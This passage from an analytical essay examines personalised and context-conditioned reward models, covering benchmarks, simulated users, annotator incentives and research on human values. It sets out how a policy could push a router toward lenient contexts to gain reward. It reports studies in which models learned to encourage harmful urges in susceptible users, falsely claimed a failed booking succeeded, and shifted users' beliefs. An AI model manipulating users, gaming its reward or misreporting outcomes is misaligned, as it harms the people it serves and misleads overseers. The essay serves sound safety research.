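Benchmarks test reward models more directly, by checking which answer a model scores higher. On PersonalRewardBench, P-GenRM had a small lead over a single reward, even though the benchmark's selection of users and prompts should favour personalised models. Using a larger model didn't change the results much. When Zhang and colleagues moved from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the lead on PRISM grew from 2 points to about 3 (66.2% against 63.4%), while the lead on Chatbot Arena shrank from more than 5 points to about 2 (73.4% against 71.1%).

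Accuracy wasn't noticeably lower for unusual users than for others. When the researchers sorted PRISM users into 50 groups by similarity of preferences, the average accuracy across groups was 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% across all choices. Individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but a very different design. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of points the user wanted addressed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators checked both, and the researchers revised the weak ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, the preferred answers scored about 4.9 for meeting the user's needs and the others about 1.5.

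No general model scored above 76% on any of the three subjects. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When it was given the user's list, it scored 98% to 99%. Earlier tests with written criteria showed the same pattern.

In the main test, Ma and colleagues withheld the user's profile from the reward models, on the grounds that ordinary reward models aren't trained to read one. The 76% therefore doesn't show that the models are bad at using personal information. They beat chance because many of the points a user wanted covered are things most people would want, such as communication with a supervisor for a question about trouble at work. The preferred answers were also slightly better in general, with helpfulness scores of about 4.9 compared with 4.3 to 4.6.

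In ordinary use, none of an assistant's candidate answers is written to avoid what the user needs. Many will cover some of the user's points and miss others, so the differences between them are subtler than in this benchmark. But a real system could use the conversation so far or ask a question. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a model has learned a lasting preference. It mostly tests whether a model can guess what is missing from a prompt.

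Giving the models a user's past questions as a raw profile lowered their accuracy. Using a separate model to turn the profile into a predicted list of points recovered the loss and often improved on the original score. Ma and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that the benchmark also predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. They compared six reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.37 after reinforcement learning, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The reward model that scored lowest on the benchmark produced the second-best policy.

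### How far to trust simulated users

Much of the evidence for conditional reward models comes from language models simulating users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour. In one version it ranked the real person's conversations, and in the other it first held its own conversations with the four models.

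The simulations were good at predicting which models people preferred overall. Their estimates of each model's popularity correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose.

| | Same favourite as the real person | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
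| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Even the overall ranking was unreliable when the difference was small. GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personalised one when it judged the real conversations, so relying on it would have given the wrong answer to the experiment's question.

The order of presentation also strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in last position best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but the bias still distorts individual judgements.

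The simulated users also behaved unlike real ones. They wrote polished messages, flattered the assistant and repeated phrases from their own profiles. They preferred safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people also brought up abortion, immigration, and Israel and Palestine. Within each type of conversation, they were far more alike than the people they imitated. A test with such users can miss much of the variety that personalisation is supposed to handle.

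Simulations of this kind are still useful for checking that an algorithm can recover differences built into the data, but they are a poor guide to how large those differences are among real people. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer simulators trained on real behaviour may do better.

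## Who sets the context, and how the choice can be manipulated

PRISM and the other datasets recorded who was judging, so researchers could take the context as given. In ordinary use, a person or a system has to supply the context, and a response can score higher under the wrong context than under the right one.

| Source of the context | How it enters | What a wrong context could gain them |
|---|---|---|
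| The user | Says who they are and what the answer is for | Answers that the assistant would refuse a stranger |
| The company deploying the assistant | Writes the system prompt | A laxer standard, such as one that counts a sale as a helpful answer |
| A classifier or router | Infers the context from the text | Nothing, but others can exploit its mistakes |
| Annotators | Make the judgements that define each context's scores | An assistant that shares their tastes or opinions |
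| The policy | Writes text that the router later reads | A higher reward |

A false context isn't always harmful. A layperson who claims to be a nurse to get a technical answer mostly just gets what they wanted. The choice of context matters more when the answer could hurt someone else, or when a company chooses a standard that its users can't see. The policy is an unusual case because it can manipulate the context without anyone intending it. If a wrong context raises the reward, training can lead the policy to it by trial and error.

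### From 10% to 30%

Small changes in the router's estimate of who is asking can matter. In the earlier medical example, a plain answer is worth 1 to laypeople and 0 to clinicians, while a technical answer is worth 0 to laypeople and 4 to clinicians. A router might weight each group's scores by that estimate.

| Router's estimate that the asker is a clinician | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
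| 10% | **0.9** | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | **1.2** |

Raising the estimate from 10% to 30% changes the winner, even though the router still rates the asker as probably a layperson. A little jargon in the question or one line in a system prompt might be enough to raise the estimate that much.

The best available reward also rises from 0.9 to 1.2. If the asker really is a layperson, the answer's value to them falls from 1 to 0.

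### Why the most generous context wins

Write $z$ for the true context and $\hat z$ for the context that the reward model applies. Training is supposed to find the answer that scores best in the true context. If the policy can influence the applied context, training searches over both:

$$\max_{y}\; r(x, z, y) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \max_{y,\,\hat z}\; r(x, \hat z, y)$$

The policy then earns the most reward when its output is scored under the most lenient context, regardless of who is asking. The bound derived by Pitis and colleagues treats a wrong guess about the context as an inference error, but here the policy is rewarded for that wrong guess.

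One context may also produce higher scores than another for no good reason, because scores from different contexts have no common zero point. This is harmless while the context stays fixed, but becomes harmful once the policy can change the context.

| Asker | Context applied | Best answer in that context | Reward | Reward with 5 subtracted from both clinician scores | Value to the asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
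| Layperson | Layperson | Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layperson | Clinician | Technical | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Clinician | Clinician | Technical | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Clinician | Layperson | Plain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the original scores, the policy gains by making laypeople look like clinicians, and after the subtraction it gains by doing the reverse. Both sets of scores predict the same human choices, so a developer could not work out which manipulation to expect from any amount of comparison data.

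Other contexts give higher rewards because their standards are easier to meet. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Asking her is still the best choice if it loses the child 1 point under either goal, because 9 is more than 1. The child then accepts a certain loss by both standards to be judged by the easier one.

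Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it learns. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept a guaranteed loss of this kind. The theorem allows relabellings that add a constant to one context's scores, and comparisons do not determine those constants.

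The agent can also gain by not asking. In a small simulated grid, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent learned to ask neither. It remained split between the two goals and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points. By the doctor's standard, it earned −0.1, but going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

An assistant could learn to avoid clarifying questions for the same reason. Suppose the router assigns a 30% chance that the user is a clinician, and the policy has no further information. Asking "Are you a clinician?" then raises the average reward from 1.2 to 1.9. But if the policy can already infer from earlier cues that the user is a layperson, asking would lower the reward from 1.2 to 1, and training would discourage the question.

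### One reply is safe, but a conversation isn't

A router that reads only the prompt, like ArmoRM's, applies the same weights to every candidate answer to that prompt, so the policy can't manipulate the weights within a single reply.

By the second turn, the prompt includes the policy's first reply. Suppose that reply uses many clinical terms, and the user, a layperson, copies a few of them into the next question. The router's estimate that the user is a clinician might rise from 10% to 30%, which raises the best available reward for that turn by 0.3. Over ten such turns the policy would gain 3 points, which would more than offset a first reply that scored 2 points below the best available.

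Whether a model would learn this in training depends on how training assigns credit. If training scores each reply separately, using fixed conversations as prompts, the first reply gets no credit for what follows. It does get that credit if training uses whole conversations.

MiCRo's router could be vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Shen and colleagues suggest that its extra context could include a user's interaction history, which would presumably contain the policy's own replies. They also say the router keeps adapting during deployment, so patterns in a policy's replies might eventually affect how the router handles other users.

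Some designs let an answer immediately influence the criteria used to judge it. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to write a rubric after reading the two answers to be judged, so a long digression in one answer could lead to a criterion about that digression. *EvoRubric* (2026) also generates criteria from the answers, but it keeps a fixed set of base criteria, uses a separate model to reject invalid proposals, and admits new criteria only if the scores they produce agree well enough with those from other proposed sets. These checks should make manipulation harder, though agreement between sets is weak protection if the same answer has skewed all of them.

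### When the AI changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, in which the AI changes the person, not just the router's estimate of them.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. A single exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. A system that scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step and maximizes the total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

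The router could be right about Bob at every step of this process. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a single reward function that takes the person's current state as context wouldn't solve the problem. The obvious way to use such a function is to score each step by the person's state at that step, which is the objective that leads to Bob's conversion.

The scores have no fixed zero point, which matters here too. If we subtract 100 from both of the converted Bob's scores, converting him never results in a higher score, but his choices in either state stay the same.

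Other objectives have different problems. Scoring everything by Bob's initial state protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but it keeps him a believer if he starts as one. Scoring everything by his final state puts no limit on influence, and Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. A system that looks only one step ahead would spare Bob, but it would choose clickbait for the immediate click, ignoring the later loss of the user's trust.

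Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI can only do nothing.

They also give an example with the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but once she is energised, she will be glad of it and want more. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of what happens to Bob, so no formula that uses only the scores can give the right answer in both cases, and someone has to decide which influence is legitimate.

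### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

In the closest experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge.

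Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores did not change from before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful worked better in some settings but backfired in others. In one task, the model had to make a booking with a tool that failed. Ordinary training taught it to lie that the booking had succeeded, while training with the filter taught it to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

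These users were simulated, and simulated users tend to be more predictable than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real people rewarded harmful answers, which seems plausible. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the model recognised a type of user but didn't change anyone's type. In another setting, it came closer to manipulating the context. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who did it had a good time, which raised their ratings of later replies. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Its first reply changed the state of the person who would rate the next one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

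No published experiment seems to have measured directly whether a policy learns to manipulate a router. The argument that it could is sound, and the results of Williams and colleagues show that models can find and exploit differences between users, but we don't know how often a policy would go on to mislead a router. Researchers could test this fairly simply by training a policy over whole conversations with simulated users whose type they know, and checking whether the router's mistakes increasingly favour the context that gives higher rewards. Some judges might be hard to manipulate only because they fail to respond enough to context. If a judge barely reacts when a developer changes its policy, as Alloula and colleagues found, it may also barely react to a false context.

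Personalisation could make it easier for a policy to target individual users. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. A personal reward model removes this protection, because the policy gets more reward by inferring whose scores apply.

Adapting a model to a group can also unintentionally change other behaviour. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four models to 13 demographic groups using three methods. The models' sycophancy changed as well as their opinions, and the pattern of change differed between groups. A company that selects a group for its users may therefore also affect how readily the assistant flatters them.

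### Annotators who want to change the result

Annotators can manipulate a reward model without changing the router. Borda count has long been known to reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a single reward inherits the problem. For example, if laypeople make up 68% of the annotators for the medical question and everyone answers honestly, the plain answer wins 50.3% of comparisons. Honest clinicians pick the plain answer about 1.8% of the time. If they stop picking it, its share falls to 49.7% and the technical answer wins.

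Misreporting can also backfire. With laypeople at 70% and the mixed answer included, the mixed answer wins when everyone is honest. Clinicians value it at 2 but prefer the technical answer. If they always choose the technical answer when they can and always reject the mixed one, the mixed answer's average win rate falls from 58.1% to 43.1%. But the plain answer's rate rises to 58.1%, so it wins, even though it is worthless to clinicians. To manipulate the result successfully, voters need to know roughly how everyone else will vote.

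In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a method that keeps annotators' reward functions separate and maximises their average. They show that in the worst case, however much data there is, one strategic annotator can reduce the policy's average value to almost nothing by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

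They also prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, is open to manipulation. A group can benefit by understating a preference. When clinicians are honest, the rule gives the technical answer 20% of the time. If they choose as if the technical answer were worth 2 to them instead of 4, while the plain answer's score stays at zero, they look worse off, and the rule gives them the technical answer a third of the time.

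A method is strategyproof if every annotator always does best by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average value. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that any rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

This worst case assumes nothing about the possible policies. A compromise is possible if a policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward function to each annotator and take the median of the annotators' weights on each feature. They then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. An annotator who already wants more technical detail than the median gains little by asking for even more. The remaining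 incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons.

The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this means it also ignores strong preferences that are honest. If 70% of annotators are laypeople, the median weight on technical detail is a layperson's weight, however much clinicians value the technical answer.

Another option is to pay annotators for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes in which annotators earn the most by answering truthfully, even when nobody can check their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The payments would also have to outweigh whatever an annotator hopes to gain by answering dishonestly, which could be a lot for someone trying to influence a model's politics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)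 treats incentives, sampling and the aggregation rule as parts of one design problem.

People can influence a ranking without lying about their preferences by choosing which prompts to judge. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies votes on a public ranking of language models. A model's supporters can favour it by voting only on prompts in the language where it does best relative to its rivals. The experiments added as many as 10,000 such votes, about 10% of the dataset. Other easily recognised kinds of prompt would work too, and the extra votes could bias later tests that reuse the same prompts.

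Conditioning on context helps with some of these problems and worsens others. If the reward model took the language as context, a flood of votes in one language should mostly affect scores in that language. Someone who misreports their tastes to a personal reward model mainly harms themselves. But splitting annotators between contexts gives each annotator more influence within their context. If 1,000 annotators are spread evenly over 100 norm domains, each domain has only ten, so one dishonest annotator supplies a tenth of its data. An annotator could also gain influence by pretending to be a clinician, which would be pointless if everyone's judgements were pooled.

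The policy can influence the annotators too, because it usually writes the answers they compare. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a model whose better answers also tend to contain certain keywords. Annotators choose those answers for their quality, but the reward model learns to favour both the quality and the keywords, so training increases both. A model could spread political propaganda or promote a brand in the same way. If the pattern appeared in only one context, fewer annotators would have a chance to notice it.

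### Verifying the context or fixing it early

The most direct defence is to take the context from a source that the policy can't influence. For example, a hospital could supply a verified label for staff accounts. The router then doesn't have to infer the user's profession, and the policy's replies can't change the label.

Verification works for only a few contexts, though. A doctor's account can show that its owner is a doctor, but the doctor may be asking as a frightened parent. Nobody can verify what an essay is for, or whether someone wants comfort or advice. Verification also requires users to give up some privacy, and it doesn't protect them from a company that deliberately sets a bad context.

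Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general defence, which is to score the agent by the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default behaviour. In their grid, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted no matter what the agent did. For a chatbot, the router could estimate the context from the conversation that a standard assistant would have had with the same user. Nobody can observe that conversation, but the user's first message is a rough substitute because the user writes it before the policy has written anything.

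If the context is fixed early in a conversation, the reward model will keep treating a nurse who mentions their job only in the fifth message as a layperson. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Developers therefore have to choose how much honest correction to give up for protection against manipulation.

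Checking the router's averages isn't enough to rule out manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose goal, winning or losing, depends on a coin toss. The player swaps the two goals beforehand because losing on purpose is much easier, yet each goal still comes up half the time. Similarly, a router could label exactly 30% of users as clinicians and still be wrong about many of them.

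### Normalising the scores

Developers can remove arbitrary differences in scoring between contexts by subtracting each context's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If these are calculated from only the plain and technical answers, the better answer in each context scores 1 and the worse one −1, so making a layperson look like a clinician doesn't raise the highest available score.

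This also removes the information that clinicians care more, so the technical answer now wins only when the router's estimate that the user is a clinician is above 50%, instead of 20%. The policy could still raise its reward by pushing that estimate to 0% or 100%, even when that is the wrong extreme, because the best available score is 1 at either extreme and 0.4 at an estimate of 30%. If the policy writes poor technical answers, it will also still gain by getting the router to classify clinicians as laypeople.

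GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group of answers, so any constant added to the rewards cancels if the whole group has the same context. But suppose the group is four conversations with a layperson, and in only one does the policy get the router to classify the user as a clinician. If the other three earn equal rewards, the misleading conversation is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, whether it gained 3 points or 0.03. Normalisation then gives a small gain from manipulation as much weight as a large one, as it did for the easy reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

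### Caution and rules for every context

When the context is uncertain, the reward model can use each answer's lowest score across the possible contexts. This resembles the cautious scoring that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested with distributional models. In the medical example, this rule gives the plain and technical answers 0 and the mixed answer 1. A weighted average would switch from the mixed answer to the technical one once the router's estimate passed a third. A cautious rule applied between estimates of 5% and 95% would keep the mixed answer throughout.

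The cautious rule therefore protects well against small changes in the estimate. But when the estimate reaches 95%, the best available reward jumps from 1 to 3.8, so a policy that can push the estimate that far gains a lot. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the rule also depends on each context's zero point, unless the developer normalises the scores first.

Some rules can apply in every context. If no context permits an answer, nobody can get it by faking a context. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes firm rules of this kind for some especially high-stakes cases, but it mostly explains the reasons for acting in certain ways, which leaves room for judgement.

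Such rules work best for requirements that all contexts share. In the medical example, a rule could forbid wrong doses, which are bad for laypeople and clinicians alike, but it couldn't settle whether a correct answer should be plain or technical. A rule also needs a judge to decide when an answer breaks it, and a policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Still, a short list of fixed rules is probably the most reliable of these defences for severe harms, because it doesn't depend on the router choosing the right context.

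### A single reward has errors that pay everywhere

A single reward has no separate context for a policy to manipulate. But if it mistakenly favours some feature, such as length, the policy can exploit the error with every user.

Recent work on rubrics shows how much harm a shared error can do, because the rubrics differ between prompts but the grading method is the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares medical policies trained with a weak judge to those trained with a strong one. With the weak judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, performance was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

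*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a policy for medical consultations on a reward that added up credit for each criterion an answer met. The policy's score rose, and its answers became four times as long. When two other models compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained policy in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But the same two judges disagreed about the trained policy's science answers, and both preferred its answers in dialogue and writing.

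*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes a case in which about 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that checked whether an answer stated some point. The trained policy made more claims, and its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

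Conditioning on context doesn't remove errors of this kind, because the scores for different contexts usually come from the same network or judge. It also adds the risk of errors that affect only some users, which are harder to find. A developer who reads a few dozen medical answers will notice that they have become four times as long. But the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with 98% of its users. A developer who read 50 of its conversations at random would see one with a gameable user on average, and would have about a 36% chance of seeing none.

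## Whether human values divide by context

A policy can manipulate a context input, so including one is justified only if context changes what people value. People clearly choose differently at a clinic than among friends. The dispute is over whether their values change between the two settings or whether the same values lead to different choices because the facts are different.

### One function can describe any choices

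Choices alone can't settle this, because anyone can rewrite several reward functions as one. In the earlier example, the careful and breezy headache answers scored 2.0 and 0.8 for a clinic, and 0.5 and 1.5 for friends. If we treat the setting as part of the outcome, these become four values of a single function:

$$U(z, y) = r_z(y)$$

where $r_z$ is the reward function for context $z$. The reverse is just as easy, since fixing $z$ in $U$ gives back a reward function for that context. "One set of values covering settings and answers together" and "a separate set of values for each setting" are therefore two descriptions of the same four numbers.

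A single utility function can fit any set of choices if its input describes the context in enough detail. Suppose someone picks answers by tossing a coin. If the context includes the exact time of each choice, one function fits every past choice perfectly but doesn't help predict the next one. People who insist that one utility function always exists are right, but its existence isn't evidence about how human values are organised.

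A more useful question is whether choices in one context help to predict choices in another. We could train two reward models and test both on new choices from context B:

$$T_{A \to B} = L_B(\text{trained on } B) - L_B(\text{trained on } A \text{ and } B)$$

Here $L_B$ is the average penalty for the model's predictions in B. If $T$ is positive, the choices from A improved those predictions, and if it is negative, they made them worse. With enough data from B, $T$ shrinks towards zero, so transfer matters most for contexts with few judgements.

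Training on A could also help a model by teaching it facts unrelated to values, such as the correct dose. To isolate a person's values, researchers could train one model on that person's choices in A and another on a stranger's choices in A. If people keep the same values across contexts, training on their own choices should help much more than training on a stranger's.

### Stable values in changing circumstances

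Perhaps the most natural view is that values stay the same while circumstances change. Someone who cares about health equally at a clinic and among friends may still want more caution from the clinic, because emergencies are more common there.

Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements supports this view. "Careful answers are better" is non-basic for anyone who would drop it on learning that the answer came from a friend. They needn't have changed their values, because the judgement rested on an assumption about the facts. Sen also pointed out that one counterexample can show that a judgement is non-basic, but no number of confirming cases can prove that it is basic, because someone may still think of a circumstance in which it fails. A developer who has found no such circumstance for a rule therefore still can't be sure that the rule doesn't depend on context.

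Psychologists have identified broad values that might stay fixed across contexts. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of value by the goals behind them, and summarised evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. The types include achievement, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and self-direction (independent thought and action). People rank them differently, and most actions serve some at the expense of others. For example, going to church might express tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism (European Social Survey, 2023). One fixed ranking can therefore lead to many different choices, depending on which values an action affects.

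On this view, a developer should train one reward model for all contexts, put the facts of each case in its input, and learn each user's priorities only once. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues took this approach when they taught robots calibrated features.

The view that people hold one set of values across contexts would be hard to defend if they traded off the same two values differently in two settings with the same relevant facts. In practice, a defender can nearly always find some fact that differs (a friend is less likely to get sued, for instance). A single reversal therefore proves little, and how well priorities transfer between settings overall is a better test.

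### Ratings as a child, a friend and a student

Several psychologists have asked people to rate their values separately for each of their roles. For *Value Consistency across Relational Roles and Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction* (2021), Russo, Barni and colleagues asked 195 Italians aged 18 to 35, 85% of them women, to rate 12 values from 1 to 6 in each of three roles. The table shows the average ratings for five of the values.

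| | As a son or daughter | As a friend | As a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5.13 | 5.65 | 5.69 |
| Politeness | 5.43 | 5.25 | 5.49 |
| Freedom | 5.44 | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| Ambition | 4.73 | 3.81 | 4.45 |
| Self-discipline | 5.14 | 3.47 | 4.79 |

The importance of most values barely changed between roles, but self-discipline mattered much less among friends. Russo and colleagues also correlated each person's 12 ratings in one role with their ratings in another. The typical correlation was about 0.74 between friend and partner, and about 0.60 between son or daughter and either of the other two roles.

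Those figures overstate how much of a person's own outlook carries over from one role to another. The whole sample's average ratings in the roles of child and friend correlate at about 0.68, so people could look consistent just by sharing the common view that honesty matters more than obedience.

Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, avoided this problem by comparing people with each other. They asked whether a teenager who values achievement at school more than other teenagers do also values it more at home. About 4,000 adolescents from six cultural groups in Israel and Germany rated four values as a family member, as a student and as a member of their country. In the two majority groups, the correlations between roles ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

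Correlations of this size could mean that priorities change between roles or that the questionnaire is noisy. Daniel and colleagues conclude that context matters, partly because of a pilot study in which 48 adolescents answered the same questions twice, 24 days apart. But the two sets of answers correlated at 0.49, which is between the Israeli and German averages, so changing the role seems to have altered the answers about as much as waiting 24 days did.

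Since the adolescents rated all the roles in one sitting, a fairer yardstick is how well the three questions about each value agreed with one another. Their average reliability was 0.65. Dividing the correlations by that figure, a standard correction for noise, raises them to about 0.65 in Israel and 0.80 in Germany. These estimates are rough, and using the same words for every role may have inflated them. Still, they suggest that most, but not all, of the differences between teenagers' priorities carry over from one role to another.

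The correlations don't capture shifts that everyone makes together. In *Value differentiation in adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012), 3,497 adolescents rated benevolence highest in the family and achievement highest at school. *Unifying work values* (2025), which applies Schwartz's theory to employment, likewise accepts that the same values appear in every part of life but that their importance depends on a person's role.

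A reward model needs few parameters to represent a shift in priorities that everyone shares. If school makes everyone care more about achievement by roughly the same amount, the model can add the same adjustment for school to each user's priorities. For 1,000 users and 100 settings, it would need 1,100 sets of numbers, rather than one for each of the 100,000 combinations. It needs separate estimates for particular combinations only where a setting changes people's priorities in different ways.

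Daniel and colleagues found a case of this among adolescents in Germany whose families came from Turkey or the former Soviet Union. These adolescents rated their values in four roles, one of which was as a member of their ethnic group. Those who valued conformity more than their peers did in that role tended to value it less in the other three. The same was true of self-direction, and the correlations for the two values ranged from −0.23 to −0.41. Among minority groups in Israel, the corresponding correlations were positive for all four values.

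Daniel and colleagues suggest that these teenagers saw conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence. A reward model that learned "values conformity" in one role and applied it in another would get the direction of the preference wrong. Someone who thinks values are stable could reply that the teenagers consistently preferred one culture's rules, and that "conformity" referred to different rules in different roles. But that reply doesn't easily explain why their ratings as family members followed the same pattern as their ratings as Germans, when one might expect them to follow their ratings as members of their ethnic group.

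People's behavior is less consistent than their stated values. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different situations. Honesty in one situation correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.23. But if every pair of tests correlates at 0.23, a child's average over nine tests should correlate with the average over nine others at about 0.73. Similarly, a few choices in one context may reveal little about a particular choice in another, even when a long record would reveal a person's general tendencies.

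Circumstances can also make people's behaviour depart from their values. A short review of this research in *The effect of counterfactual treatment* (2025) lists shortages of time and money among the constraints that can lead people to neglect values they hold. A reward model trained on such choices could treat the effects of a tight budget as preferences.

### Standards that belong to a setting

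The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods have different rules for who should get them. Medical care should go to people who are ill, public offices to people who are qualified, and luxuries to people who pay for them. Injustice arises when success in one sphere buys advantages in another, as when a rich patient pays to jump the queue for surgery. On this view, no payment is large enough to make the queue-jumping acceptable, because the rule exists to prevent that exchange.

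Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, similarly holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people shared it. If a patient tells a doctor about heavy drinking, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. An assistant that can read someone's email needs to know these norms, and a single score for how sensitive each fact is wouldn't supply them.

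Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, extend this kind of argument to AI. They define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through customary approval and disapproval. A writing assistant for a fantasy game, for example, can describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. They also stress that norms are often arbitrary, which limits how far knowledge of one norm helps predict another. Knowing a country's table manners wouldn't help someone work out which side of the road it drives on.

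In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that people struggle to tell vital rules from arbitrary ones, because breaking either kind brings the same social punishment. If so, an annotator's strong reaction to an answer is poor evidence that the rule it broke should apply everywhere. Leibo and colleagues conclude that societies hold together through courts, negotiation and habits of compromise, and don't need everyone to share the same values.

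Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should meet the standards of their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They object to pooling partly because it confuses the judgement that an answer meets a particular norm with an overall preference for that answer. They think learning a reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

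On this view, each domain should have its own reward function or rubric, with standards agreed by the people concerned and a procedure for cases where domains conflict. Developers wouldn't have to train each one from scratch, since naming a role may supply much of the standard. Leibo and colleagues point out that a robot built on a language model and told to behave like a human janitor will already treat a stray phone, but not a sweet wrapper, as probably belonging to someone.

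One difficulty is that domains overlap. A doctor whose friend describes a headache over dinner has to choose between the standards of medicine and friendship, or combine them, which is hard to do without comparing them. A follower of Walzer can reply that people settle such cases by argument and precedent, without fixed weights. A system that answered thousands of these questions would still show some regular pattern, which an observer could describe with weights. But as with the single utility function, those weights would describe the decisions without justifying them.

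Strong transfer between domains would be evidence against separate norms. An example would be courtroom judgements greatly improving predictions about medical answers, even after allowing for general knowledge and writing quality.

### The same act between different people

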